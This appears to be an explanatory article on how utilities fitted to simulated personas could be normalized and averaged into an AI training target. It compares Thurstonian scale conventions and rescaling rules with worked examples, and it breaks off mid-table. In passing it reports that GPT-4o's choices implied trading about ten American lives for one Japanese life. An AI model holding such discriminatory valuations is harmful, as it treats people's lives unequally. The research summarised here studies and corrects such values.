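# Normalizing simulated personas' utility scales before averaging them into an AI target

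## How are simulated people used to set an AI's values?

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks the way they want. The target for this training usually comes from human annotators, who compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model toward the ones they prefer. Some researchers have tried using a language model to simulate these people instead. They give it a description of somebody, such as a married 52-year-old nurse in Ohio who votes Republican, and ask it to answer as that person would. They repeat this with many descriptions and questions, combine the answers, and train another model to match the result.

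Simulated people cost little to survey and can answer thousands of questions, which would exhaust a real panel. They may not answer like the people they represent, and even if they do, someone still has to decide how to combine their answers. If each simulated person's likes and dislikes are expressed as numbers, the average depends on how large those numbers are, and their size is partly a matter of convention.

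### The basic terms

A *persona* is a simulated person, made by giving a language model a profile in its prompt and instructing it to answer in character. An *outcome* is a short text describing a state of the world or a policy. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses outcomes as different as "You receive a kayak" and "An asteroid impacts Earth causing global devastation." Much of the method described below comes from this paper, most of whose authors work at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

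In a *forced choice*, the model receives two outcomes labeled A and B and must reply with one letter. Mazeika and colleagues present each pair twenty times, ten in each order, and record how often the model picks each outcome. When they offered GPT-4o either $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever came first. It chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000, and the car when they cut the sum to $1,000. They therefore interpret the constant "A" as indifference, and averaging over the two orders turns it into an even split.

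A *utility function* assigns a number to every outcome, so that x gets a higher number than y exactly when the chooser prefers x to y. For a finite list of outcomes, such a function exists if the preferences are complete (the chooser can compare any two outcomes) and transitive (a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z). Any numbers that keep the outcomes in the same order represent these preferences equally well. If someone prefers $500,000 to a horse and a horse to a kayak, for example, the utilities could be 3, 2 and 1 or 100, 2 and 1.

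The gaps between utilities become meaningful once the chooser also ranks *lotteries*, which are gambles over outcomes. A chooser who maximizes expected utility values a lottery at the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose our horse-lover is indifferent between getting the horse for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of the $500,000 and a 90% chance of the kayak. Then the horse's utility must be one tenth of the way from the kayak's to the money's. The scale's zero point and unit are still arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit, but changing them doesn't change that proportion.

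Mazeika and colleagues instead infer utilities from how consistently a model picks one outcome over another. They fit a Thurstonian model, a statistical model that gives each outcome a normally distributed utility, and the resulting numbers also have an arbitrary zero and unit. They then tested the utilities on lotteries and found that in more capable models, a lottery's utility is closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, which it should equal. In that test, the models answered as themselves, without a persona.

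With these pieces one can write down the *mean-utility target*. Take n personas, and let u_i(x) be the utility of outcome x for persona i. The target is

U(x) = (1/n) · [u_1(x) + u_2(x) + … + u_n(x)]

and an AI that had learned it would prefer x to y whenever U(x) is greater than U(y).

### The simulated citizen assembly

Nobody seems to have trained a model on this formula. The closest published experiment is the simulated citizen assembly in *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues had found values in existing models that they considered plainly undesirable. For instance, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers wanted to replace such values with those of a more defensible group. They chose a citizen assembly, in which ordinary people selected at random to represent the public work through a contested issue together.

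The researchers started with 373 outcomes, which make 69,378 possible pairs, and sampled 12,746 of those pairs as questions. They assigned six simulated citizens to each question. The citizens' profiles came from the U.S. Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey and gave age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state of residence. The survey does not record party, so the researchers made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican at random, with equal chances. The language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct played all the citizens. Each citizen voted for one of the two outcomes, and the share of the six votes each outcome received became the assembly's answer.

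Next they trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 10,196 of the questions. Write p for the share of citizens who chose the first outcome, and q for the probability that the model chooses it, treating the two letters as the only possible replies. The training penalty for that question is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is smallest when q equals p. If four citizens in six prefer a national carbon tax to some other outcome, the model learns to pick the tax two times in three. A second penalty keeps the model's internal activations on ordinary text close to what they were, so that it does not lose its general abilities along the way.

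On the 2,550 held-out questions, the model sided with the assembly's majority 73.2% of the time before training and 90.6% after, which removed about two thirds of the original disagreement. This is a solid result for such a simple method, but the held-out questions were new pairings of the same 373 outcomes, and each outcome had appeared in about 55 training questions on average. A separate set of policy proposals gives better evidence that the change carries over to other questions. On those, the trained model moved out of the tight political cluster that most language models form. A modest drawback was that the model named its own highest-utility option less often in open-ended questions, 30.0% of the time after training compared with 36.6% before.

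How well the votes represent the American public is much less certain. Six voters are a small sample. If the underlying population of personas splits 60 to 40, six random draws will produce a majority for the less popular side about 18% of the time and a tie about 28% of the time. The half-and-half rule leaves out independents. The prompt also told Democrats not to assume far-left views and Republicans not to assume moderate ones. These uneven instructions probably pulled the votes to the right. In the later NeurIPS version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept and warn against treating it as a finished tool.

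The citizens in this assembly also don't deliberate. Each one reads a question and votes without hearing from the other five. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares debates among simulated citizens with a real deliberative poll. It finds that a simulated debate can look like deliberation without matching the population's views, and without the personas changing their minds because of what others said. Adding a discussion round to the pipeline would therefore not, by itself, bring it closer to a real assembly.

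### Averaging votes and averaging utilities

The assembly produces a vote share for each pair of outcomes, and every vote counts equally, however much the citizen cares. Mazeika and colleagues did not fit a utility function to each citizen, which would have been difficult because every question had a separate group of six. They therefore never had to decide what unit a citizen's utilities come in.

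Suppose six personas must choose between a stadium and a clinic. Four prefer the stadium by 1 unit of utility each, and two prefer the clinic by 5 units each. The stadium would win a vote four to two, but the clinic has the higher mean utility, because the stadium's average advantage is (4 × 1 − 2 × 5)/6 = −1. The main attraction of a mean-utility target is that it can reflect preference intensity, meaning how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. But if we record the two clinic supporters' utilities in a unit five times as large, each of their gaps becomes 1. The stadium's average advantage is then (4 − 2)/6 = 1/3, so the stadium wins, although nothing about the six personas has changed.

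Pooled votes cannot supply the missing information. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what such comparisons can reveal about a population. It models each person as choosing the better outcome with a probability that rises with the gap between the two outcomes' utilities. Unless that probability rises linearly with the gap, two populations can have identical vote shares but different mean utilities. With only one comparison per person, a public that is indifferent looks the same as one split evenly between two groups with strong, opposing preferences.

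A second reason for wanting utilities is consistency. Majority preferences can form a cycle even when every voter's own preferences are consistent. If one persona ranks three outcomes a, b, c, another ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b, then two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a. A model that matches those vote shares has no best outcome to aim for. Mean utilities avoid this problem because they give each outcome a single number, so the outcomes can always be ranked, apart from ties.

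Votes can also yield a consistent ranking if they are counted differently, which weakens this second reason. Halpern and colleagues describe a result about the standard way of fitting one score per answer to many people's pooled comparisons. Under ideal conditions, with every pairwise vote share known, the fitted scores rank the answers by their Borda score, which is the average share of votes an answer would win against a randomly drawn rival. Votes are therefore enough to produce a ranking without cycles, and the reason to use utilities is to measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

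In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if a society's preferences over lotteries obey the rules of expected utility, and if society is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this theorem to justify considering only weighted sums. But the theorem does not fix the weights. Multiplying one persona's utilities by ten has the same effect as multiplying its weight by ten, so giving every persona equal weight has no definite meaning until someone sets the scales of their utilities.

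The mean is one of several candidate rules for aggregating people's preferences. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists equal weighting alongside population weighting, maximizing the welfare of the worst-off, random choice and several other rules, and treats the choice among them as a choice of normative priorities. Differences in utility scales are a problem only for the rules that compare or add up people's utilities.

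### Utilities fitted to single personas

Utilities must be estimated for each persona before they can be averaged, and more has been published on this step. Mazeika and colleagues prompted Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with lines such as "You are Joe Biden" and fitted utilities to its choices among 150 U.S. policy proposals. They repeated this for more than 30 political entities, including individual politicians and what they call representative party averages, and mapped the results alongside ordinary language models. The map's main axis, which accounts for 74% of the variation, runs from the political left to the political right.

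In an appendix they also report how closely the simulated politicians' utilities correlate. The correlations range from 0.13, for Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump, to 0.98, for Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, so the personas differ in roughly the pattern an observer of American politics would expect. Even Sanders and Trump correlate positively, perhaps because the outcomes may well include some on which nearly everyone agrees. The sample prompt in that appendix, for example, has the politician choose between preserving OpenAI's model weights and saving a child from terminal illness. Correlations are unaffected by the shift and scale of the utilities. Multiplying all of Trump's utilities by a hundred would leave the 0.13 unchanged, but it would make an average over the politicians almost entirely Trump's.

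Mazeika and colleagues do not explain how they formed the party averages. They may have averaged the fitted utilities of each party's simulated politicians, in a unit they do not state. Or they may have prompted the model to answer as a typical Democrat or Republican, which involves no averaging of numbers. Either way, they used the averages as points on the map and did not train a model on them.

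Mazeika and colleagues raise one doubt about comparing utilities between models. Each model judges an outcome against what it believes about the current state of the world, so a model that already believes cancer has been cured may assign little utility to the news that it has been. The same presumably applies to personas, since a simulated millionaire and a simulated student have different amounts of money when somebody offers them $10. This problem is separate from the choice of scale, so stretching or shrinking a persona's utilities would not fix it.

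Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, fit utilities separately for each persona on a larger scale. They gave the model Gemma-3-27B fifteen paragraph-long character descriptions, including a mathematician and an evil persona, and measured each character's preferences over the same 500 tasks, as well as the model's preferences without a character. The evil persona's utilities correlate negatively with the default assistant's, at −0.146 in their main comparison. This correlation, like those between the politicians, does not depend on the shift or scale of either persona's utilities. They study how a model represents preferences internally, so they do not need to average utilities across personas.

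Other work addresses related problems. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), personas such as a utilitarian philosopher score scenarios from 0 to 100, and the experiment measures how closely weighted mixtures of the scores can match a target. The prompt sets the scale, but its endpoints mean different things for different personas: 0 is "maximally harmful" for the utilitarian and "clearly illegal or high liability" for another. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) compares rescaling rules for fitted utilities, including one that stretches each set to common endpoints and one that standardizes its spread. But each set belongs to a value that a text can express, not to a person, and the winning rule was chosen because it gave the most stable numbers.

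As of December 2026, no published work appears to average utilities fitted to personas into a training target for an AI, or to compare how different normalizations across personas would change such a target. Theoretical work offers little help because it tends to assume the scales are already set. For example, Halpern and colleagues bound how much welfare a model can lose by learning from comparisons alone, but they assume that every person's utilities already lie between 0 and 1.

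## What scale does a fitted utility have, and what happens if it is averaged as it stands?

The simplest way to put preferences on a scale is to ask everyone for a score from 1 to 10. Tsukida and Gupta (2011), in *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data*, warn that one person's 3 may not mean the same as another's. They suggest asking people which of two options is better and using a statistical model to turn the answers into numbers. Those numbers still need a unit, which by default comes from how much a chooser's answers vary. If a researcher fits each persona separately, each gets its own unit, and the average depends on how those units compare.

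### The Thurstonian model

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone introduced the model in 1927. It represents the utility of an outcome x as a random number, normally distributed with mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x). In each comparison of x with y, the model draws one value for each outcome, and the higher value wins. If the draws are independent, their difference is also normal, with mean μ(x) − μ(y) and variance σ²(x) + σ²(y). The probability that x wins is therefore

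P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. It is 50% at z = 0, 84% at z = 1 and 98% at z = 2. The mean μ(x) is the fitted utility of x.

A fitting program chooses the means and standard deviations that make the recorded answers as probable as possible. In their main experiments, Mazeika and colleagues estimate 1,000 of these parameters, two for each of 500 outcomes, from 8,965 of the 124,750 possible pairs. They first compare each outcome with two others and fit a rough model. In each later round they add 500 pairs and refit, favoring pairs whose estimated means are close and whose outcomes have appeared in few comparisons. Close pairs are informative because their answers vary, whereas twenty identical answers show only that the gap is large.

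In Thurstone's original use, as Tsukida and Gupta describe it, many people answer, and the share who prefer x estimates P(x over y), so the whole group has a single scale. With personas, the researcher asks one character the same question many times. The noise then measures how much that character's answers vary, and each character has its own scale.

To see what the answers leave open, replace every μ by aμ + b and every σ by aσ, where a is any positive number. The numerator in the formula becomes

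[aμ(x) + b] − [aμ(y) + b] = a[μ(x) − μ(y)]

and the denominator becomes a√[σ²(x) + σ²(y)]. The two a's cancel, so every predicted probability stays the same. However many answers the researcher collects, they cannot favor one choice of a and b over another.

Now suppose the program returns a_i·u_i(x) + b_i for persona i instead of u_i(x). The difference between two outcomes in the mean-utility target is then

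U(x) − U(y) = (1/n) · Σ a_i [u_i(x) − u_i(y)]

The shifts b_i drop out because each adds the same amount to every outcome, so they cannot affect which outcome the average favors. The factors a_i remain and act as voting weights.

### The shape of the noise

Utilities are fixed "up to shift and scale" only if the noise is normal. The main alternative, the Bradley-Terry model, uses the logistic distribution, which has fatter tails. Tsukida and Gupta note that the two distributions give very similar results when they have the same variance. The logistic produces slightly smaller gaps for nearly even pairs and slightly larger gaps for lopsided ones.

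These small differences can matter in an average. If a persona picks x over y 60% of the time, the utility gap is 0.25 under normal noise and 0.22 under logistic noise of the same variance. If it picks x 99% of the time, the gaps are 2.33 and 2.53. Suppose ten personas prefer a new rail line to a reservoir 60% of the time, and an eleventh prefers the reservoir 99% of the time. When the gaps are added up, the rail line wins by 2.53 to 2.33 under normal noise, but the reservoir wins by 2.53 to 2.24 under logistic noise. No shift or rescaling turns one set of utilities into the other, because the larger gap is about nine times the smaller under normal noise and about eleven times under logistic noise.

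In principle, the answers can show which noise shape is right, because utility gaps have to add up. If a persona picks x over y 84% of the time and y over z 84% of the time, normal noise of equal size for each outcome implies that it picks x over z 97.7% of the time. Logistic noise implies 96.6%. Distinguishing the two from one triple of outcomes would take several hundred answers per pair, and Mazeika and colleagues collect 20. Pooling many triples would help, but they also fit a separate σ for each outcome, and adjusting those σs can mask the difference.

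Lotteries provide another check on the spacing of the utilities, because the expected-utility rule can hold for only one spacing. Mazeika and colleagues found that capable models roughly follow the rule, which is some evidence that assuming normal noise gives a sensible spacing, though personas would need their own test.

The model also assumes that the two draws are independent. Tsukida and Gupta give the general formula for the variance of the difference as σ²(x) + σ²(y) − 2ρσ(x)σ(y), where ρ is the correlation between the draws. A carbon tax of $50 a ton is so similar to one of $60 a ton that whatever makes a persona favor one at a given moment probably makes it favor the other too. Their draws would then rise and fall together, and even a tiny gap between their mean utilities would produce consistent answers. A model that assumes ρ = 0 tends to overestimate the gap from those answers.

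### How consistency becomes weight

Researchers usually choose a by fixing the size of the noise. In Case V, the most popular version of Thurstone's model, every outcome has the same σ. Tsukida and Gupta set σ² to 1/2, so that the difference between two draws has a standard deviation of 1, which is the noise unit. Others set σ² to 1, which multiplies every gap by √2 (about 1.41). Either convention is fine for comparing personas if the researcher uses the same one throughout, since multiplying every utility by the same factor doesn't change which outcome has the highest average.

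Both conventions, however, treat all personas as equally noisy, so any difference in consistency appears as a difference in utility. If one persona picks the rail line in 18 of 20 answers and another picks the reservoir in 12 of 20, their utility gaps are 1.28 and 0.25 noise units. In an average, the first persona therefore outweighs five copies of the second. Yet the second may care just as much about the choice and answer more erratically.

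The same thing happens over a whole outcome list. Mazeika and colleagues report each model's *average confidence*, the share of answers that go to the more frequently chosen outcome, averaged over pairs. GPT-4o's is 90.3%. A program that answers at random scores 58.7% rather than 50%, because twenty random answers seldom split exactly ten to ten.

Suppose the utility gaps across all pairs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, measured in noise units. Apart from sampling error, the average confidence is then

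1/2 + arctan(τ)/π

and solving for τ gives the spread that goes with each level of consistency.

| Average confidence | Standard deviation of the gaps, in noise units |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.32 |
| 75% | 1.00 |
| 90.3% (GPT-4o) | 3.18 |
| 95% | 6.31 |
| 99% | 31.8 |

A persona as consistent as GPT-4o would have about three times the weight of one that averages 75%, and one that averages 99% would have about ten times GPT-4o's weight. The most consistent personas would therefore dominate a plain average in noise units, even if they were a small minority. If three personas in a hundred averaged 99% and the rest 75%, those three would contribute almost as much spread as the other 97 combined.

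Some of this inconsistency has little to do with anyone's values. For example, if some profiles make the model more prone to answer "A" regardless of which option it labels, those personas get less weight in the average because of the order of the options.

The scale also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. For a one-letter answer with the options in a fixed order, halving the temperature doubles the log-odds of the more likely letter, which doubles the utility gap under the logistic model. Changing a temperature shared by all personas therefore multiplies their utilities by roughly the same factor, apart from order effects, until the temperature is so low that the answers become unanimous.

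### What existing software and studies do

Mazeika and colleagues estimate a separate σ for every outcome, so they have no single noise level to set to 1, and they don't name another unit when they describe the fitting procedure. They do mention that their utilities lie roughly between −3 and 3, which is about the range one would expect from 500 numbers with a standard deviation of 1. By the calculation above, GPT-4o's utilities in noise units should have a standard deviation of about 2.2 and reach nearly 7 in either direction. Their code therefore probably standardizes the utilities, although the range is only indirect evidence.

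The online tutorial *Extracting Utility Functions from LLMs*, which rebuilds their method, standardizes the utilities in its code. Each time the program computes its predictions, it subtracts the average of the means from each mean and divides by their standard deviation. It rescales the variances to match, so the predictions barely change. The utilities it returns always have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a chooser's consistency affects only the variances, which most users would ignore.

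A researcher who averaged this program's output across personas would be applying variance normalization, perhaps without knowing it. Averaging the output of a program that fixed the noise at 1 would instead give consistent personas more weight. "We averaged the fitted utilities" could describe either rule, so anyone who reports such an average should also report the unit.

Standardizing was reasonable for Mazeika and colleagues' purposes, because their lottery test compares errors across models and so requires a common unit. In noise units, a more decisive model would have more widely spread utilities. Its error would therefore be larger, even if it followed the expected-utility rule just as closely relative to that spread.

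Gilg and colleagues convert each persona's utilities to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 before comparing how much different personas like mathematics, fiction or harmful requests. They do this because the shift and scale of the utilities are indeterminate. Standardizing makes the personas' profiles easier to compare, but it doesn't show that the personas care equally about their tasks, and Gilg and colleagues don't claim that it does.

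In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) report centering their utilities but no other normalization. They fitted utilities for seven language models in four domains, including animal species and political policies, and shifted each set to mean 0. They then promised the models a high- or low-utility outcome as a reward for good writing, and found that the better reward did not improve the writing. Centering fixes the offset b but leaves the scale a free. This does not affect their main comparison, because they draw the high and low outcomes from the top and bottom thirds of the same ranking.

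They also pooled the pairs from all 28 fits to test whether a larger utility gap led to better writing. Here the unit does matter, because a gap of 2 should mean the same thing in every fit. The average gap in their data was 2.18, which is also the distance between the means of the top and bottom thirds of a standard normal distribution. Their utilities therefore probably had a standard deviation close to 1 in each fit, though they mention only centering.

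### Personas that never waver

Fixing the noise at 1 fails when a persona always gives the same answer. Suppose it picks the rail line over the reservoir 20 times out of 20. If the utility gap between them is d noise units, the probability of this record is Φ(d)²⁰, which is 63% for a gap of 2, 97% for a gap of 3 and 99.9% for a gap of 4. A larger gap always fits better, so there is no finite best estimate.

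Statisticians call this problem *separation*, and it affects both the normal and logistic models. It occurs if the outcomes can be split into two groups so that the persona always prefers outcomes in one group to those in the other. This can happen even when the persona wavers on most questions. For example, a persona might go back and forth between a kayak and a horse but always reject an asteroid that devastates the Earth. The asteroid then has no finite utility, but the distance between the kayak and the horse is still well defined.

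Unanimous pairs are probably common. If GPT-4o's gaps had the spread in the table, more than half of randomly chosen pairs would produce twenty identical answers. Most of these pairs do no harm, because other comparisons link the two outcomes through intermediate ones. If the persona gives mixed answers when comparing x with y, and also when comparing y with z, the gap between x and z is finite even if the persona never picks z over x. This is another reason to concentrate on close pairs, as Mazeika and colleagues do. A longer outcome list is more likely to contain such intermediate outcomes.

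Tsukida and Gupta discuss several remedies for what they call "the 0/1 problem." One is to leave out the unanimous pairs, which they reject because it discards evidence of strong preferences. Another is to move half a vote to the losing side, so that 20 to 0 becomes 19.5 to 0.5 and the gap becomes 1.96. But the same correction gives a gap of 1.64 with 10 answers per pair and 2.58 with 100, so the weight of a unanimous persona depends on how many times the researcher repeated the question.

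A prior has a similar effect. Tsukida and Gupta suggest assuming beforehand that the utilities come from a standard normal distribution, which penalizes extreme values. For a single pair with 20 identical answers, the best estimate of the gap under this prior is about 2.0. Doubling the prior's standard deviation raises it to about 2.5. Software can also add its own priors, as mantiuk's Matlab package *pwcmp* does to reduce bias in the fitted scale. That is useful for measuring a single scale, but the prior would also help determine a very consistent persona's weight in the average.

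Tsukida and Gupta prefer to maximize the likelihood over all pairs together, arguing that the other comparisons will keep the utilities finite. This works when the answers vary enough to link the outcomes. If a persona never contradicts itself on any pair, no comparison limits the utilities, and doubling them all improves the fit.

For such a persona, the fitted utilities depend on when the program maximizing the likelihood stops. With plain gradient ascent on a single unanimous pair, reaching a utility gap of 4 takes more than twenty times as many steps as reaching 3. A program that stops after a fixed number of steps will therefore return plausible utilities, with no warning that larger ones would fit better. Mazeika and colleagues describe an optional last step that adds artificial answers for untested pairs whose outcomes the model already predicts with high confidence, and then refits.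 If those answers count the favorite as a certain winner, the refit will spread the utilities further apart.

Standardizing the utilities gives such a persona a finite scale, but the spacing between its outcomes remains arbitrary. If a persona always ranks x above y above z, the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 3, 1.1, 1 can both fit its answers arbitrarily well, provided the noise is small enough. The answers determine only the ranking, and the spacing comes from the prior, the starting values or the stopping rule. This problem is more likely when researchers ask each question only once or set the temperature to zero. Zhou and Ackerman used a temperature of zero but asked each question in both orders, which leaves some room for the answers to vary.

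A researcher can detect the problem by refitting each persona's utilities with a weaker prior or more steps. If the ordinary personas' utilities barely change while one persona's keep growing, that persona's weight is an artifact of the fitting settings. Adding outcomes of intermediate value would be a better remedy than strengthening the prior, because the persona's own answers would then determine the gap.

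### Scale heterogeneity

Researchers who study consumers' choices have long known that consistency and strength of preference are hard to separate. They call differences in consistency between people or groups *scale heterogeneity*. The standard reference is a 1993 paper by Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere on comparing choice models fitted to different data sets. In such a model, the coefficient on price equals how much people care about price multiplied by a scale factor that gets smaller as their choices get noisier. If all of one group's coefficients are twice another's, its members may care twice as much about everything or answer with half as much noise.

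Swait and Louviere proposed a test in two stages. The researcher first fits both groups together, assuming the same tastes but allowing one group's coefficients to be a constant multiple of the other's. If this fits about as well as two separate models, the groups differ at most in scale. The researcher then checks whether the multiple differs from 1. Plotting one group's coefficients against the other's gives a quick preview, since the points will lie near a straight line through the origin if only the scale differs.

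The same test would work on personas. Two simulated voters might rank a list of policies identically, with gaps in the same proportions, while one has fitted utilities three times as large as the other's. The test would detect the factor of three but not its cause, because the choices reveal only g/s, where g is the strength of a persona's preference between two outcomes and s is the standard deviation of its noise. A persona with strong preferences and noisy answers can look the same as one with mild preferences and steady answers.

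Marketing analysts usually respond to this problem by comparing ratios of coefficients, such as how much money a person would give up for a shorter commute, because the scale factor cancels. Ratios don't help in building a mean-utility target, which requires weighing one persona's utility gap against another's. Averaging raw utilities in noise units assumes that s is the same for everyone. If s varies, noisier personas lose influence in proportion to their noise.

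### Counting just-noticeable differences

A serious argument for using the noise unit is that a person's well-being consists of steps they can barely notice, and that one such step should count equally for everybody. Francis Edgeworth, a founder of mathematical economics, proposed this in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He borrowed the idea from psychologists who measured sensation by the smallest difference in weight or brightness a subject could detect.

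In 1952 the statistician Leo Goodman and the economist Harry Markowitz turned the idea into a rule for social choice. They assumed that each person can distinguish only a finite number of levels of preference, and that moving up one level has the same ethical significance for everyone, from any starting level. Under their rule, society should choose the option with the highest total of levels, summed across people.

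The economist Yew-Kwang Ng offered a deeper argument in 1975. He assumed a weak form of majority rule: society should prefer x to y if at least half the people prefer x and nobody prefers y. If moving from y to x gives half the population a barely noticeable gain and the other half a loss slightly too small to notice, the first half prefer x and the second half are indifferent, so society should prefer x. This holds however close the loss comes to being noticeable, so one person's barely noticeable gain must count for at least as much as another's barely noticeable loss. Swapping the two halves gives the same result with the roles reversed, so the two people's steps must count equally.

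Ng's principle is hard to reject, since it only overrides people who don't notice any difference. But its conclusion is much stronger than it looks, because it lets us compare utility between people, which seemed impossible from choices alone.

Psychologists often define a just-noticeable difference as one that a subject detects 75% of the time. In the Thurstonian model, a persona picks the better of two outcomes 75% of the time when their utilities differ by 0.67 noise units. Averaging utilities in noise units is therefore the same as counting just-noticeable differences, apart from a factor common to all personas. Setting the threshold at 80% or 90% would change only that factor, as long as everyone's noise has the same shape. Noise units also have a practical advantage over range and variance normalization, because adding an outcome to the list does not by itself change the gap between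 two outcomes already on it.

The main moral objection is that the rule favors people who make fine distinctions. Suppose one person can distinguish a hundred levels between the worst outcome and the best, and another can distinguish only ten. The first has ten times the influence on a choice between those outcomes, though both may regard the worst as a catastrophe. Edgeworth accepted this kind of inequality. He thought some people, including the wellborn and men in general, had a greater capacity for pleasure and might deserve a larger share of resources.

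A utilitarian can answer that if someone really gets more out of life, giving that person more weight counts everyone's well-being accurately. The disagreement is then about whether each noticeable step contains the same amount of well-being. Ng's argument gives no independent evidence that it does. Ng infers that the steps should count equally from a principle about what society should do when some people can't tell the difference. Someone who thinks an unnoticed loss can still be a real loss, and a larger one for some people than for others, will reject the principle.

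Another objection is that answers can be noisy for reasons other than an inability to notice a difference. Someone may hesitate between two careers because the considerations are hard to weigh, even though the choice matters enormously. A persona's answers may also be noisy because its profile doesn't fully determine them. Whether the noise is related to how strongly the simulated person would care is an empirical question.

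The opposite error is also possible, because some differences are easy to notice but hardly matter. Almost anyone would choose $20 over $10 every time, and saving 61 lives over saving 60. In Zhou and Ackerman's data, when outcomes differed only in how many members of the same species, religion or nationality they saved, the fitted utility almost always rose with the number saved, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. If each extra dollar counts as a noticeable step, $10 and $500,000 are hundreds of thousands of steps apart, and the number of steps is the same for a millionaire as for a student.

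Such a count follows arithmetic too closely to serve as a measure of well-being.

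## Do different rescaling rules choose different outcomes?

The noise unit sets a persona's scale by how consistently that persona answers. Most other proposals divide a persona's fitted utilities by their spread over the outcome list, so that every persona ends up with the same spread. But there are several ways to measure spread, and the choice can change which outcome has the highest average.

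### The rules as weights

Each rule amounts to a set of weights. If w_i is the weight of persona i, the target becomes

U(x) = (1/n) · Σ w_i u_i(x), with w_i = 1/(spread of u_i)

and raw averaging is the case in which every w_i equals 1. Some versions also subtract a persona's lowest or mean utility before dividing, but a shift can't change the winner.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) compares six rescaling rules. It mostly discusses how to weigh moral theories when unsure which is correct, but the same mathematics applies to weighing different people's utilities.

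Range normalization divides by the distance between the persona's worst and best outcomes:

max u_i − min u_i

Variance normalization divides by the standard deviation. With k outcomes on the list, and m_i as the mean of persona i's utilities, this is

√[ (1/k) · Σ (u_i(x) − m_i)² ]

Mean-absolute-difference normalization divides by the average gap between two outcomes, taken over all k(k − 1)/2 pairs:

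[2/(k(k − 1))] · Σ |u_i(x) − u_i(y)|

Median-deviation normalization divides by the average distance from the persona's median utility, med_i:

(1/k) · Σ |u_i(x) − med_i|

The remaining two are max-mean, which divides by max u_i − m_i, and mean-min, which divides by m_i − min u_i. Armstrong (2018) compares five of the six in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* and finds max-mean the most appealing, because it measures how much someone gains by getting their first choice instead of a random one.

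Computer scientists who study voting often use another rule, *unit-sum*, which rescales each person's utilities to add up to 1. Aziz (2019), in *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities*, compares it to giving every voter one vote to divide among the options. The sum depends on where the zero is. If each person's worst outcome gets 0, the sum is k times the mean-min distance, where k is the number of outcomes, so unit-sum and mean-min choose the same outcome.

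A commenter on Armstrong's post proposes rescaling utilities so that an extra dollar has the same value for everyone. Each persona's weight is then 1/[u_i(one dollar more) − u_i(no change)]. This works badly for a persona who hardly cares about money, because dividing by a tiny difference gives that persona an enormous weight.

### Six personas, three winners

Suppose six personas have the following utilities, in noise units, for the outcomes X, Y, Z, R, S and T.

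| Persona | X | Y | Z | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| O1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| O2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| O3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B1 and B2 divide the outcomes into good and bad ones and are indifferent within each group. O1, O2 and O3 each have one favorite and one least favorite outcome, with everything else in the middle. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call these shapes *bipolar* and *outlier*, respectively. D cares only about Z.

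The raw totals are 7, 6, 11, 6, 4 and 4, so Z wins, and dividing by six to get averages would not change the order. D contributes 8 of Z's 11 points. Aziz warns that an unnormalized sum favors the people with "the most magnified utilities," in this case D.

Range normalization divides the B and O utilities by 2 and D's by 8. Z's total falls to 2.5 because D now contributes only 1 point, and X wins with 3.5.

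Variance normalization uses each persona's standard deviation. The B personas have a mean utility of 1 and every outcome is 1 away from it, so their standard deviation is 1. The O personas also have a mean of 1, but four of their outcomes are at the mean and only two are 1 away, so their variance is 2/6 and their standard deviation is 0.58. D has a mean of 1.33 and a standard deviation of 2.98.

Subtracting the means and dividing gives X a score of 1 from each B, 0 from each O and −0.45 from D, for a total of 1.55. Y gets −1 from each B, 1.73 from each O and −0.45 from D, for a total of 2.75, so Y wins. The O personas have more weight relative to the B personas than under range normalization, although both groups' utilities run from 0 to 2.

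The other rules work the same way, using these spreads:

| Measure of spread | B1, B2 | O1, O2, O3 | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 0.58 | 2.98 |
| Mean absolute difference | 1.20 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| Median deviation | 1 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Max-mean | 1 | 1 | 6.67 |
| Mean-min | 1 | 1 | 1.33 |

The next table gives the totals under every rule. The rows have different units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

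| Rule | X | Y | Z | R | S | T | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw averaging | 7 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 4 | Z |
| Range | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | X |
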